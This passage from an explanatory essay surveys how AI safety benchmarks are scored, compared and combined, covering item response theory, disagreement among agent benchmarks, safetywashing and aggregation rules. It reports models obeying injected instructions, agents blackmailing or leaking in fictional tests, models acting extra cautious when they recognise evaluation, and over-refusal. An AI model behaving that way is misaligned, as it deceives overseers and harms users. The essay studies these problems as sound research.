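Stewart and colleagues also compared 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic. If a single refusal ability determined every response, models with the same ability should be equally likely to pass an item, whichever company made them. Psychologists use this check, called *differential item functioning*, to find exam questions that favour one group over another of equal ability.

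When the researchers matched the models on one overall ability, they still flagged 13 items as producing different results for the two companies. If there were no real differences, the chance of flagging even one item would have been only 5%. When they matched the models separately on standard, contextual and copyright ability, only one flagged item remained.

This is consistent with the overall score treating models as equal when they have different strengths, but doesn't prove it. The separate abilities come from the same items that the researchers were checking, so a real difference between the companies on copyright, for example, could be counted as a difference in copyright ability and go undetected. Models from one company also share training methods, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models.

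The comparison also doesn't show which company's models are safer. OpenAI's models passed 86.6% of the items on average and Anthropic's passed 88.9%, but the method adjusts for such overall differences by design. The gap between closed and open-weight models was much larger, at 77.6% versus 50.7%, yet no item met the threshold in that comparison. The test found no specific items on which open-weight models did worse than expected for their ability.

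All these results also depend on HELM Safety's scoring. Two language models judged each response, and the researchers counted it as a pass only if both gave it full marks. The newest models in the data date from late 2025.

### Do tests of agents agree?

Benchmarks for agents cover a wider range of behaviour, and they agree even less on how models rank. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models on four benchmarks in May 2026. AgentHarm measures how far an agent goes along with a malicious user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure how often prompt injection succeeds. ODCV-Bench measures how often an agent breaks ethical or legal limits under pressure to reach a target.

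Five of the models show how much the results can differ. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is less safe:

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench but followed the injected instructions in every AgentDojo test.

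To measure agreement across all four benchmarks, the researchers used *Kendall's W*, which adds up each model's ranks and compares the spread of the totals with the largest spread possible. W is 1 if all the benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 if every model has the same total. For the 11 models that completed every benchmark, W was 0.10. Four random rankings would have a W of 0.25 on average, so the benchmarks agreed slightly less than chance would suggest. Random rankings would show at least this much agreement 94% of the time.

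This comparison is weaker than it looks. Ten of the 11 models failed no cases on InjecAgent, and the other failed one of 50. InjecAgent therefore barely separates these models, and the result depends mainly on the other three benchmarks. Eleven models are also too few to rule out moderate agreement. Even the strongest correlation, −0.53 between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, was not statistically significant after correction for testing six pairs.

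AgentDojo contains several simulated workplaces, including a bank and a travel service. The rankings from the four with enough data agreed closely, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.92, so random noise is not the whole explanation. AgentDojo seems to measure something consistent that the other benchmarks don't.

In July, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger comparison, testing the same 18 models on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. The median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22. Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, 0.89, but it judged only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge to be harmless.

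Wang and colleagues emphasise that such disagreement doesn't make any of the benchmarks invalid, since resisting a malicious user and judging a record are different tasks. It does mean that a company can't substitute one score for another. Tests of similar behaviour agreed much more closely. After the researchers adjusted for general knowledge, scores on AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test correlated at 0.72 across 19 models, though the uncertainty was large, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97.

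Scoring rules can also distort a ranking. R-Judge's main metric, F1, combines two rates: the share of unsafe records that a model catches and the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. If a proportion π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. R-Judge therefore has the same weakness as a refusal benchmark without harmless prompts, where a model can score well by refusing everything.

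### How much the choice of models matters

In an early result from Wang and colleagues, based on seven models, those with better AgentHarm scores seemed worse at recognising harmless records (a correlation of −0.64). This looked like another trade-off between caution and over-caution, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. The change is a reason to be wary of all these correlations.

The researchers then drew random groups of seven models from the 18. A quarter of the groups produced a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even starting from all 18, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer's models were left out.

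The trade-off between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard is much less vulnerable to this problem, because it comes from 134 models and has an obvious explanation. But those models are a particular selection too. Of the original 192, 36 were from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the newest Anthropic models were from the 4.5 generation. Closely related models probably behave similarly, so these 134 provide less evidence than 134 independent models would.

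The share of variance that one factor explains also depends on the choice of benchmarks. If Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had added five near-copies of HarmBench to their eight benchmarks, one factor would have explained much more than 47% of the variance, even though no model would have behaved differently. Adding copies of a chess program shifts Elo ratings in a similar way. The percentages describe these eight benchmarks, and no single percentage applies to AI safety in general.

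### The case for one dimension

Some evidence does support treating safety as one quantity. One factor explained nearly half the variance across eight benchmarks, which is a large share given how different the benchmarks are. Two of the three factors were moderately correlated, and so were most of the harm topics within HarmBench. Correlations between topics other than copyright were often between about 0.65 and 0.85.

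The strongest support for treating safety as one quantity comes from Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*. They tested 61 model configurations from five families on MultiJail, a set of 3,150 harmful prompts covering 18 categories of harm in 10 languages. They ran each prompt ten times on each configuration, which produced about 1.9 million responses. The first dimension accounted for 7.37 times as much variation as the second, well above the threshold of 3 that the researchers had set for treating the responses as one-dimensional.

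Models that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a refusal mechanism shared across topics. A second benchmark, XSafety, gave a much less decisive ratio of 3.31, which they call borderline. The 61 configurations cover only 16 underlying models, with repeats at different randomness settings, so the number of independent cases is small.

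These results agree with the HarmBench audit more than their headline findings suggest. In both studies, refusal rates on different topics mostly rise and fall together. The extra dimensions appear when a benchmark adds a different kind of task, such as reproducing a memorised text, answering a harmless question or avoiding a popular falsehood. A single score for refusing harmful requests is therefore fairly defensible, as long as readers don't treat it as a measure of safety in general.

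Even that number leaves out some variation between languages. In MultiJail, 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, contrary to the usual expectation that models are least safe in languages with little training data. Grok models complied with 22.0% of the prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali, so the same model could pose different risks to English and Bengali speakers.

A total can also be useful without measuring one attribute. RoboCup@Home picked a reasonable winner by adding up points from navigation, speech and grasping. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite safety score can rank models overall and that this is enough for some purposes. They object to treating a higher rank as evidence that a model is safer in a particular respect. The overall rank is enough for a customer who wants the best overall balance under an agreed set of weights, but not for one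 who worries mainly about prompt injection.

### Behaviour outside these studies

The factor studies mostly cover responses to single prompts. They leave out many of the behaviours that worry AI safety researchers most, so nobody knows whether these behaviours would form additional factors or fall under the existing ones.

There is little reason to expect a model's dangerous capabilities to match its refusal rate, since a model may know how to make a pathogen and still refuse to explain it. Spagliardi and colleagues analysed WMDP-Bio, which tests knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. But they analysed each benchmark separately, and only 29 models were tested on this one, so we can't tell from their results whether such knowledge rises or falls with refusal.

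The truthfulness factor may not capture deception, because it depends heavily on TruthfulQA, where a model fails by repeating a common falsehood. A model that knows the correct answer and hides it for its own purposes could still do very well on that test. Li and colleagues catalogue 40 agent benchmarks, six of which deal mainly with autonomy and control, including self-replication, covert sabotage and resistance to shutdown. Their comparison of rankings included none of the six. To find out how these behaviours relate to refusal, researchers would have to test the same large group of models for both.

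Wang and colleagues ran a small preliminary test using 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information. After adjusting for general knowledge, they found a correlation of 0.41 between R-Judge scores and avoiding this misconduct among 18 models. The correlation fell to 0.23 when they expanded the group to 25 models.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. Item response theory predicts which items a model of a given ability should pass, so the researchers checked for models that failed easy items but passed hard ones. Set to flag 10% of ordinary models, the check caught 90% of the runs in which a model was extra cautious only in its weakest category of harm, and 97% of those in which a particular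 phrase triggered the caution.

When the model was extra cautious throughout, the check caught only 35% of the runs, because the responses looked like those of an ordinary, stricter model. Comparing the model's new ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of these runs, but that works only if the model behaved normally the first time. The researchers used instructions to make the model cautious, and they note that a model trained to avoid detection might be harder to catch.

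## Do safety scores rise simply because models become more capable?

Models have become better at mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and these improvements also raise their scores on some safety tests. On TruthfulQA, for example, a model that knows more will tend to repeat fewer popular falsehoods, even if nobody has tried to make it more honest. If a score climbs with every stronger model, people who fund AI safety research can't treat the rise as evidence that the research worked.

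In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to test whether safety scores rise simply because models become more capable. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains, which they think people can do without intending to mislead anyone.

### The safetywashing test

Ren and colleagues first needed a measure of general capability. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put every benchmark on the same scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then used *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of the results that varies most between models:

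C = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

The capability score C combines a model's rescaled results on 12 benchmarks, z₁ to z₁₂, using weights w₁ to w₁₂ calculated in the analysis. C captured 71% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks and serves much the same purpose as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The next step was to rank the models by capability and by their results on a safety benchmark, reversing the scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. *Spearman's correlation* measures how well two rankings agree. Without ties, it is

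ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

The results for the chat models ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
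|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular falsehoods | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people would prefer | 0.79 |
| RuLES Red Team | Keeping to rules when a user tries to trick the model | 0.16 |
| HarmBench, direct requests | Not complying with harmful requests | −0.18 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | The same, when the request comes with a jailbreak | −0.31 |
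| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers | −0.89 |

ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with the capability score slightly more strongly than GSM8K did (0.81) and much more strongly than MATH did (0.62), even though GSM8K and MATH are mathematics tests that went into the score. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability.

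A benchmark's research area was a poor predictor of whether its scores correlated with capability. ANLI, a set of deliberately tricky reading questions, and a set of computer-generated jailbreaks are both classed as "adversarial robustness", but their correlations with capability were 0.82 and −0.28 respectively. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to track capability while tests of a model's tendencies may not, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation.

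The link between TruthfulQA scores and capability may also help explain why Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that truthfulness and refusal were almost unrelated. Truthfulness seems to depend heavily on the facts a model has learned, and refusal on how its developer trained it to respond.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and eight of the 26 were different sizes of Qwen 1.5, so the exact figures are out of date. More recent results also suggest that more capable models don't reliably behave more safely. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined agents are to behave dangerously, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena. It used LMArena ratings to measure capability, whereas Ren and colleagues had treated them as an alignment benchmark.

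*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark on human rights in everyday life, scores capability and harm separately. Claude Opus 4.8 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.71 points on capability but did 0.09 points worse on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 points higher on avoiding harm.

### When incompetence looks like safety

A weak model can score well on safety because it is unable to do harm. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that complies with a request to forge a document but can't operate the software counts as safe. Wang and colleagues list this among the limits of their audit of agent-safety benchmarks. If developers made such an agent better at using tools, its safety score could fall even if it complied with no more harmful requests.

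Sometimes the result depends on how testers count failed runs. On InjecAgent, a prompt-injection test, Llama 3.1 8B produced a valid output in only 116 of 300 cases. It resisted 32% of the attacks if invalid outputs are excluded, 12% if they count as successful attacks, and 74% if they count as safe. More capable models generally produced fewer invalid outputs, so the choice of how to count them affects weak models most.

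A model can also look dangerous because it is less capable. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, gave small models extra training on particular tasks and then tested their safety. After training on multiple-choice science questions, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters answered many harmful requests with a single letter. LlamaGuard, the model that judged the responses, labelled many of these answers unsafe, even though a single letter gives no help with a harmful request. Anyone who saw only the safety score might have concluded that the training had made the model more likely to help with such requests.

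### The metric and the sample

Even for a single benchmark, the link with capability can depend on the metric. Wang and colleagues compared how well 20 models judged the agents' records in R-Judge with their scores on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA:

| R-Judge metric | What it rewards | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Catching unsafe records without too many false alarms | 0.76 | 0.62 |
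| Balanced accuracy | Getting both safe and unsafe records right | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Recall | Catching unsafe records | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Specificity | Recognising safe records | 0.16 | 0.07 |

A model needs no skill to get perfect specificity by calling every record safe, or perfect recall by calling every record unsafe. Either approach would get only 50% for balanced accuracy, because a higher score requires telling safe records from unsafe ones, and more knowledgeable models are evidently better at that. A developer who wanted to show that R-Judge was independent of capability could report specificity, while a critic could use F1 from the same runs to show the opposite.

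The correlations also depend on which models are included. The correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 across the first nine models but fell to 0.16 across 20. The early trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm similarly disappeared, as their correlation went from −0.64 to +0.02.

Some of this is chance. If two scores are unrelated, their correlations in random samples of n models have a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.41 for seven models, 0.24 for 18 and 0.10 for 100. A correlation of −0.64 among seven models is therefore unremarkable. Chance alone is a less convincing explanation for the correlation of 0.85 among nine models, which were probably an unusual group.

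In the audit's fictional scenarios about blackmail and leaking, the more knowledgeable of 21 models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and avoiding misconduct. Among 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.54 to +0.22, so it is unclear whether greater capability improves or worsens behavior.

Differences between individual models were much clearer. o3-mini, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had similar knowledge scores, but their safety scores in these scenarios were 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19. These two knowledge tests don't measure whatever made o3-mini behave so much better.

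### Questions that mix safety and reasoning

A benchmark can also mix questions that depend on reasoning with questions that don't. The Allen Institute for AI's *BenchMIRT* (2026) tries to distinguish them using a form of item response theory that estimates several abilities for each model. The institute fitted it to the results of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, ten for safety and six for general reasoning. The method didn't use information about which benchmark each question came from, but it produced two main dimensions, which the institute identified as safety and general reasoning.

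The table gives each benchmark's correlation with the two dimensions. For safety it gives only the size, because the direction of that dimension is arbitrary:

| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | −0.89 | 0.21 |

BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes. One of its questions describes a grandson and a grandfather trying to book an Uber, and a model must both keep track of who did what and avoid assumptions about age. A low score may therefore reflect poor reading comprehension rather than prejudice.

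Ren and colleagues found that scores had a correlation of −0.37 with capability on the part of BBQ where the text leaves the answer open, but +0.77 on the part where the text supplies the answer. They criticise Google DeepMind for reporting the second part as a safety result, since BBQ's creators had included it only for comparison.

XSTest's score depends about equally on both dimensions, which makes sense because a model needs some reasoning to see that the question about a can of coke is harmless. WildJailbreak's harmless prompts also lean towards reasoning, but they make up only 250 of its 2,250 items, so a model that refuses everything scores 89% if every item counts equally. But the evidence on harmless prompts is mixed. In Wang and colleagues' much smaller sample, the correlation between capability and answering XSTest's harmless prompts was only 0.21, which could easily be chance.

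HarmBench's copyright questions were much less closely related to safety than its other questions, which agrees with what Stewart and colleagues found using a different method. BenchMIRT also correctly predicted 79% of held-out responses, compared with 70% for a simpler method that used only each model's overall benchmark score. So measuring the abilities separately keeps information that an average loses.

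The two dimensions still depend on which benchmarks and models Ai2 included. Six of the 16 benchmarks test reasoning, so a reasoning dimension was likely to appear, and other kinds of safety test might have produced a third dimension. The data also cover only models released by March 2025. The method itself is open to some doubt as well. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test results for which statisticians designed the method.

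### What a correlation proves

A safety benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with capability, because competence can prevent harm. A model that gives correct drug doses is safer for patients than one that gets them wrong, whether the improvement came from a safety team or from more training data.

A high correlation between capability and safety scores does not prove that capability caused the better scores. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Newer AI models likewise tend to have had more computing power and more safety training, so safety scores could rise with capability even if safety training caused all of the improvement.

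Ren and colleagues' results for *base models*, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained as assistants, help separate these explanations. Among 27 base models, TruthfulQA scores still correlated with capability at 0.70. Safety training as a chat assistant can't explain that, so capability probably accounts for much of the link. On HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks, the correlation between safety scores and capability was −0.79 for base models and −0.31 for chat models. Training may have partly offset the tendency of stronger models to give more usable answers to harmful requests, but the two groups contained different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

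A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test that gave every model a random score would have a correlation near zero. A correlation also doesn't measure how much scores change. If each stronger model scores a tenth of a point higher than the last, the correlation is perfect, but the improvement is negligible.

Ren and colleagues conclude that research money should go to safety problems that will remain or get worse as models grow, such as sycophancy, rather than to problems that will shrink. This is sensible when a problem will shrink far enough and soon enough. But a company using a model for medical advice today can't wait for the next generation, and a steady decline in errors may still leave too many.

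They also reject the idea that overall risk falls as models improve. Gaining knowledge raised models' TruthfulQA scores but made them less safe by WMDP's measure, because they also knew more that could help someone make a weapon.

### Adjusting for capability

The simplest remedy is to publish capability results beside the safety score, along with the correlation between them. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting this correlation for every new safety benchmark. Readers can then see whether a model is safer than others of similar ability.

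An adjusted score makes the comparison explicit. Suppose that, across existing models, the expected safety score is 20 + 0.8 × capability:

| Imaginary model | Capability | Safety score | Expected score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60 | 70 | 68 | +2 |
| New | 80 | 82 | 84 | −2 |

The new model's safety score is 12 points higher, but its adjusted score is 4 points lower, because a typical model would have gained 16 points from the same increase in capability. The raw scores of 70 and 82 matter more to a customer choosing between the two models, since the harm people experience depends on what a model does rather than on how it compares with expectations. The adjusted score is more useful for judging whether the developer's safety work achieved anything unusual.

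This adjustment assumes that the capability measure covers the abilities that affect safety scores. Wang and colleagues used ranks instead of a straight line, but they adjusted only for MMLU and GPQA, which test knowledge rather than planning or tool use. An agent's skill with a web browser could still affect its adjusted safety score. The adjustment also assumes that the pattern among existing models holds for new ones, which is doubtful when a new model is more capable than any used to fit the line.

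A more serious problem is that the adjustment can remove real progress. If developers improved their safety training every year while their models also became more capable, that training might account for 8 of the 16 points in the example. The adjustment would still subtract all 16, because the line attributes them all to capability. An adjusted score can therefore show which developer is ahead of the trend, but it may miss progress the whole field has made.

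Experiments on a single model avoid much of this problem. Researchers can test a model, apply a safety method and test it again, much as chess testers measured improvements in software by running two versions of a program on the same computer. They still need to measure capability both times, because the method may make the model less useful. For extra training, Vishnubhotla and colleagues similarly recommend choosing the settings that work best for a stated task, then reporting both accuracy on that task and safety.

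Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such rules. In earlier work on image recognition, researchers had proposed robustness scores that controlled for general accuracy, but later studies gradually went back to scores that didn't. Ren and colleagues would rather build the control into the metric. They give the example of *calibration*, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

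A common measure of calibration is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, where lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence c in its answer and is right a share a of the time, it equals

(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 85% is underconfident, yet it gets a better (lower) score of about 0.06 because it answers correctly more often.

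Dropping the second part of the Brier score formula leaves only the calibration error. Among the chat models, Brier scores on MMLU, reversed so that higher was better, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure based on calibration error alone. Few safety benchmarks can be separated this neatly, since nobody has a formula for how much of a refusal or an act of blackmail is due to capability and how much is due to safety training.

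## What happens when several safety results are combined into one number?

Anyone who combines safety results has to choose a rule for doing so, and the choice can decide which model comes first. Here are three imaginary models, with results from 0 to 1 on three criteria and three ways of combining them:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Truthfulness | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
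|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.724 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.730 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.722 | 0.40 |

The arithmetic mean of three results x, y and z is (x + y + z)/3, the geometric mean is the cube root of x × y × z, and the minimum is the lowest of the three. C ranks first and B last by the arithmetic mean, but they swap places under the other two rules.

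The rules can disagree because no model here *Pareto-dominates* another, which would require being at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If C had a truthfulness of 0.85, it would dominate both A and B, and all three rules would rank it first. So the choice of rule matters most when the models have different strengths, which is also when people most want help choosing.

Each result in the table is already an average over many items. Model A answers half of all harmless requests, but the average doesn't show whether it refuses at random or answers everything about cooking and nothing about medicine. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues argued in a 2023 article in *Science* that aggregate figures throughout AI research give little idea of where a system will fail, and that outsiders often can't find out because researchers seldom publish results item by item.

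### How far one result can make up for another

The arithmetic mean is *compensatory*, meaning that a high result on one criterion can make up for a low result on another. C is 0.40 behind A on truthfulness but 0.04 ahead on refusal and 0.45 ahead on answering harmless requests, so it wins overall. Anyone who uses the mean accepts that a point gained on one criterion is worth a point lost on another, however low the second result already is. This would make little sense for a company that wants a model to answer factual questions.

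Statisticians have the same problem when they rank countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four social and economic indicators with one that scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, although life in the two countries would be very different. Their geometric means are 2.14 and 6.

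The geometric mean still allows compensation, but a gain counts for more when the result being improved is low. If each country raises its second indicator by one point, the first country's geometric mean rises by about 0.4 and the second's by about 0.2. A developer judged this way would have good reason to improve its model's worst result. A model that refuses everything would score 0, whereas an ordinary average of harmful requests refused and harmless requests answered would give it 50%.

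The geometric mean also gives odd results. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 20% of harmless ones scores 0.44, below the 0.50 of a model that refuses half of all requests at random. The first model is too cautious, but it is somewhat better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Ranking by the minimum allows no compensation. This makes sense if a system is only as safe as its weakest point, for example because attackers will look for that point. But a model with results of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.71 would rank below B, whose best result is 0.74. Using the minimum also requires comparing results across criteria, such as deciding that 0.72 on refusal is worse than 0.73 on truthfulness.

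A *veto rule* is another non-compensatory method, and RoCKIn's disqualifying behaviours worked this way. If a model must score at least 0.45 on every criterion, and those that pass are ranked by arithmetic mean, C fails and A wins. If the pass mark is 0.55, A fails too and only B is left. The value judgement now lies in choosing the pass mark, which sets how bad a result must be before high scores on other criteria can't make up for it.

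The handbook recommends non-compensatory methods when several goals are equally legitimate and a gain on one can't make up for a loss on another. Its example is economic growth and environmental damage. Many people would also think that if a model gives truthful answers more often but helps more people build weapons, the gain doesn't make up for the harm.

### Choosing the weights

With a weighted average, each of the three models can win under weights that someone might plausibly defend:

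| Weights for refusal, answering and truthfulness | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.750 | 0.730 | **0.780** |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | **0.763** | 0.730 | 0.685 |
| 20%, 35%, 45% | 0.725 | **0.732** | 0.711 |

The OECD handbook points out that the weights in an average act as rates of exchange, although people usually think of them as measures of importance. If truthfulness has a weight of 50% and refusal has a weight of 25%, a model can lose two points on refusal for every point it gains on truthfulness and keep the same total. Someone who says that truthfulness is "twice as important" may not have meant to accept that trade-off.

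The handbook calls weights, including equal ones, "essentially value judgements". It also warns about double counting, which happens when two indicators measure nearly the same thing and that thing gets both their weights. A safety average that included both HarmBench and SORRY-Bench would double count in this way. Statistics alone can't settle whether to drop one, because correlated indicators may still measure different things that both matter.

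One way to set weights is to give each expert in a group 100 points to divide among the indicators. According to the handbook, this works for up to about ten or twelve indicators, beyond which the experts get overloaded and inconsistent. For the broadest choices, such as how much the environment matters compared with the economy, it suggests that ordinary voters should set the weights. How to weigh refusing harmful requests against answering harmless ones seems to be partly this kind of choice, though AI developers and benchmark makers currently make it mostly themselves.

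The handbook's most useful advice is to try several reasonable methods and report how much the ranking changes. It does this for an index of 23 countries' technological achievement, using five ways of setting the weights. Finland comes first every time, once in a tie, but Norway's position ranges from 5th to 16th. Readers can therefore trust Finland's rank but not Norway's exact one. If a safety leaderboard published ranges like these, its readers could tell which positions depended on the weights.

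### Ranking by win rate

Some benchmarks combine only the models' rankings on each criterion instead of averaging their scores. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) calls these benchmarks *ordinal* and those that average scores *cardinal*. A common ordinal method is the *win rate*, which compares every pair of models on every criterion and scores each model by the share of its comparisons that it wins.

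Comparing A, B and C with one another on three criteria gives each model six comparisons. C wins four, A wins three and B wins two. Two weak models, D and E, then enter the benchmark. D's results on the three criteria are 0.60, 0.45 and 0.70, and E's are 0.58, 0.44 and 0.69.

| Model | Wins among A, B and C | Wins after D and E enter |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 6 | 9 of 12 |
| B | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
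| C | 4 of 6 | 8 of 12 |

Adding D and E has moved A ahead of C into first place, although neither A nor C has changed. A and B beat D and E on every measure, so nobody would choose D or E, but C scores lower than D and E on truthfulness. The developer of A could therefore reach first place by entering two poor models.

The same thing happens with real models. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) used results on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, from Stanford's general benchmark project, HELM. They ranked 15 models on high-school world history by accuracy, speed and length of answer, then averaged each model's three ranks, which gives the same order as the win rate. Claude 3 Opus came third. When they added a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all the others but faster than Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. They found reversals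 like this in 44 of the 57 subjects.

### Arrow's theorem

A cleverer way of combining the rankings can't remove every such problem. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved this about elections, where a voting rule has to turn many people's rankings of the candidates into one. In a benchmark, the models are the candidates and the criteria are the voters. With at least three models and at least two criteria, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all of these conditions:

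- *Universal domain:* the rule accepts any possible combination of rankings.
- *Social ordering:* the result is a complete ranking without circles.
- *Weak Pareto:* if one model ranks above another on every criterion, it ranks above it overall.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* the overall order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each criterion, and not on any other model.
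- *Non-dictatorship:* no single criterion always decides the overall order.

The win rate breaks independence, as models D and E showed. Majority voting, where one model beats another if it does better on more criteria, keeps independence but can produce circles. In the formal logic part of MMLU, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. Gordienko and colleagues found circles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Ranking the models by refusal alone satisfies every condition except non-dictatorship, but it ignores all the other criteria.

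How much this matters in practice depends on universal domain, because real results don't come in every possible combination. Gordienko and colleagues prove that majority voting gives a ranking without circles if the criteria are *single-peaked*, meaning that the models can be arranged along a line where each criterion has a best point and models rank lower on that criterion the further they are from that point in either direction. For example, if models differed only in how readily they refuse, the strictest would rank highest on tests of harmful requests and the most lenient on tests of harmless requests, so majority voting would give a ranking without circles.

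In about 41% of the combinations of models and metrics tested, the results were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. The results for A, B and C are not single-peaked, because each comes last on one criterion. Majority voting can still produce a ranking, here C, A, B, because single-peakedness is sufficient but not necessary.

### The price of a common scale

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. It does not apply to the arithmetic mean, which uses the scores themselves. Adding other systems to the benchmark does not change the means of A, B and C (0.75, 0.73 and 0.78), and the mean also meets the theorem's other conditions. But using the mean requires somebody to decide how large a difference on one criterion equals a given difference on another.

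This decision is easy to miss when every result already runs from 0 to 1. A rise in refusal from 0.95 to 0.99 and a rise in answering from 0.50 to 0.54 both add 0.04, but the first removes 80% of the failures and the second removes 8%. Zhang and Hardt add that some tasks are easier to improve on than others, so an average gives developers more credit for the easy ones. And if the scores on one task are much more spread out than the rest, that task can almost determine the ranking by itself.

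*Normalisation* means converting results to a common scale before combining them. One popular method, *min–max*, gives the worst model 0 and the best model 1 on each criterion:

normalised result = (result − lowest result) / (highest result − lowest result)

After this conversion, the averages for A, B and C are 0.617, 0.453 and 0.667, so C still leads. But if D and E are included, the averages for the first three become 0.673, 0.585 and 0.667, and A leads. The lowest refusal result drops from 0.72 to 0.58, which raises the converted value of A's 0.95, while C's converted results don't change. Each model's average now depends on which other models are included, because their results set the scale. Converting each result to its distance from the group's average, in standard deviations, also makes the scale depend on the group.

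Testers can avoid this by fixing the ends of the scale in advance, for example at the result of random answering and at a target they consider good enough, but they then have to defend the target. The choice of scale also overlaps with the choice of rule for combining results, since ranking by the geometric mean gives the same order as ranking by the arithmetic mean of the results' logarithms.

### Broad benchmarks have less stable rankings

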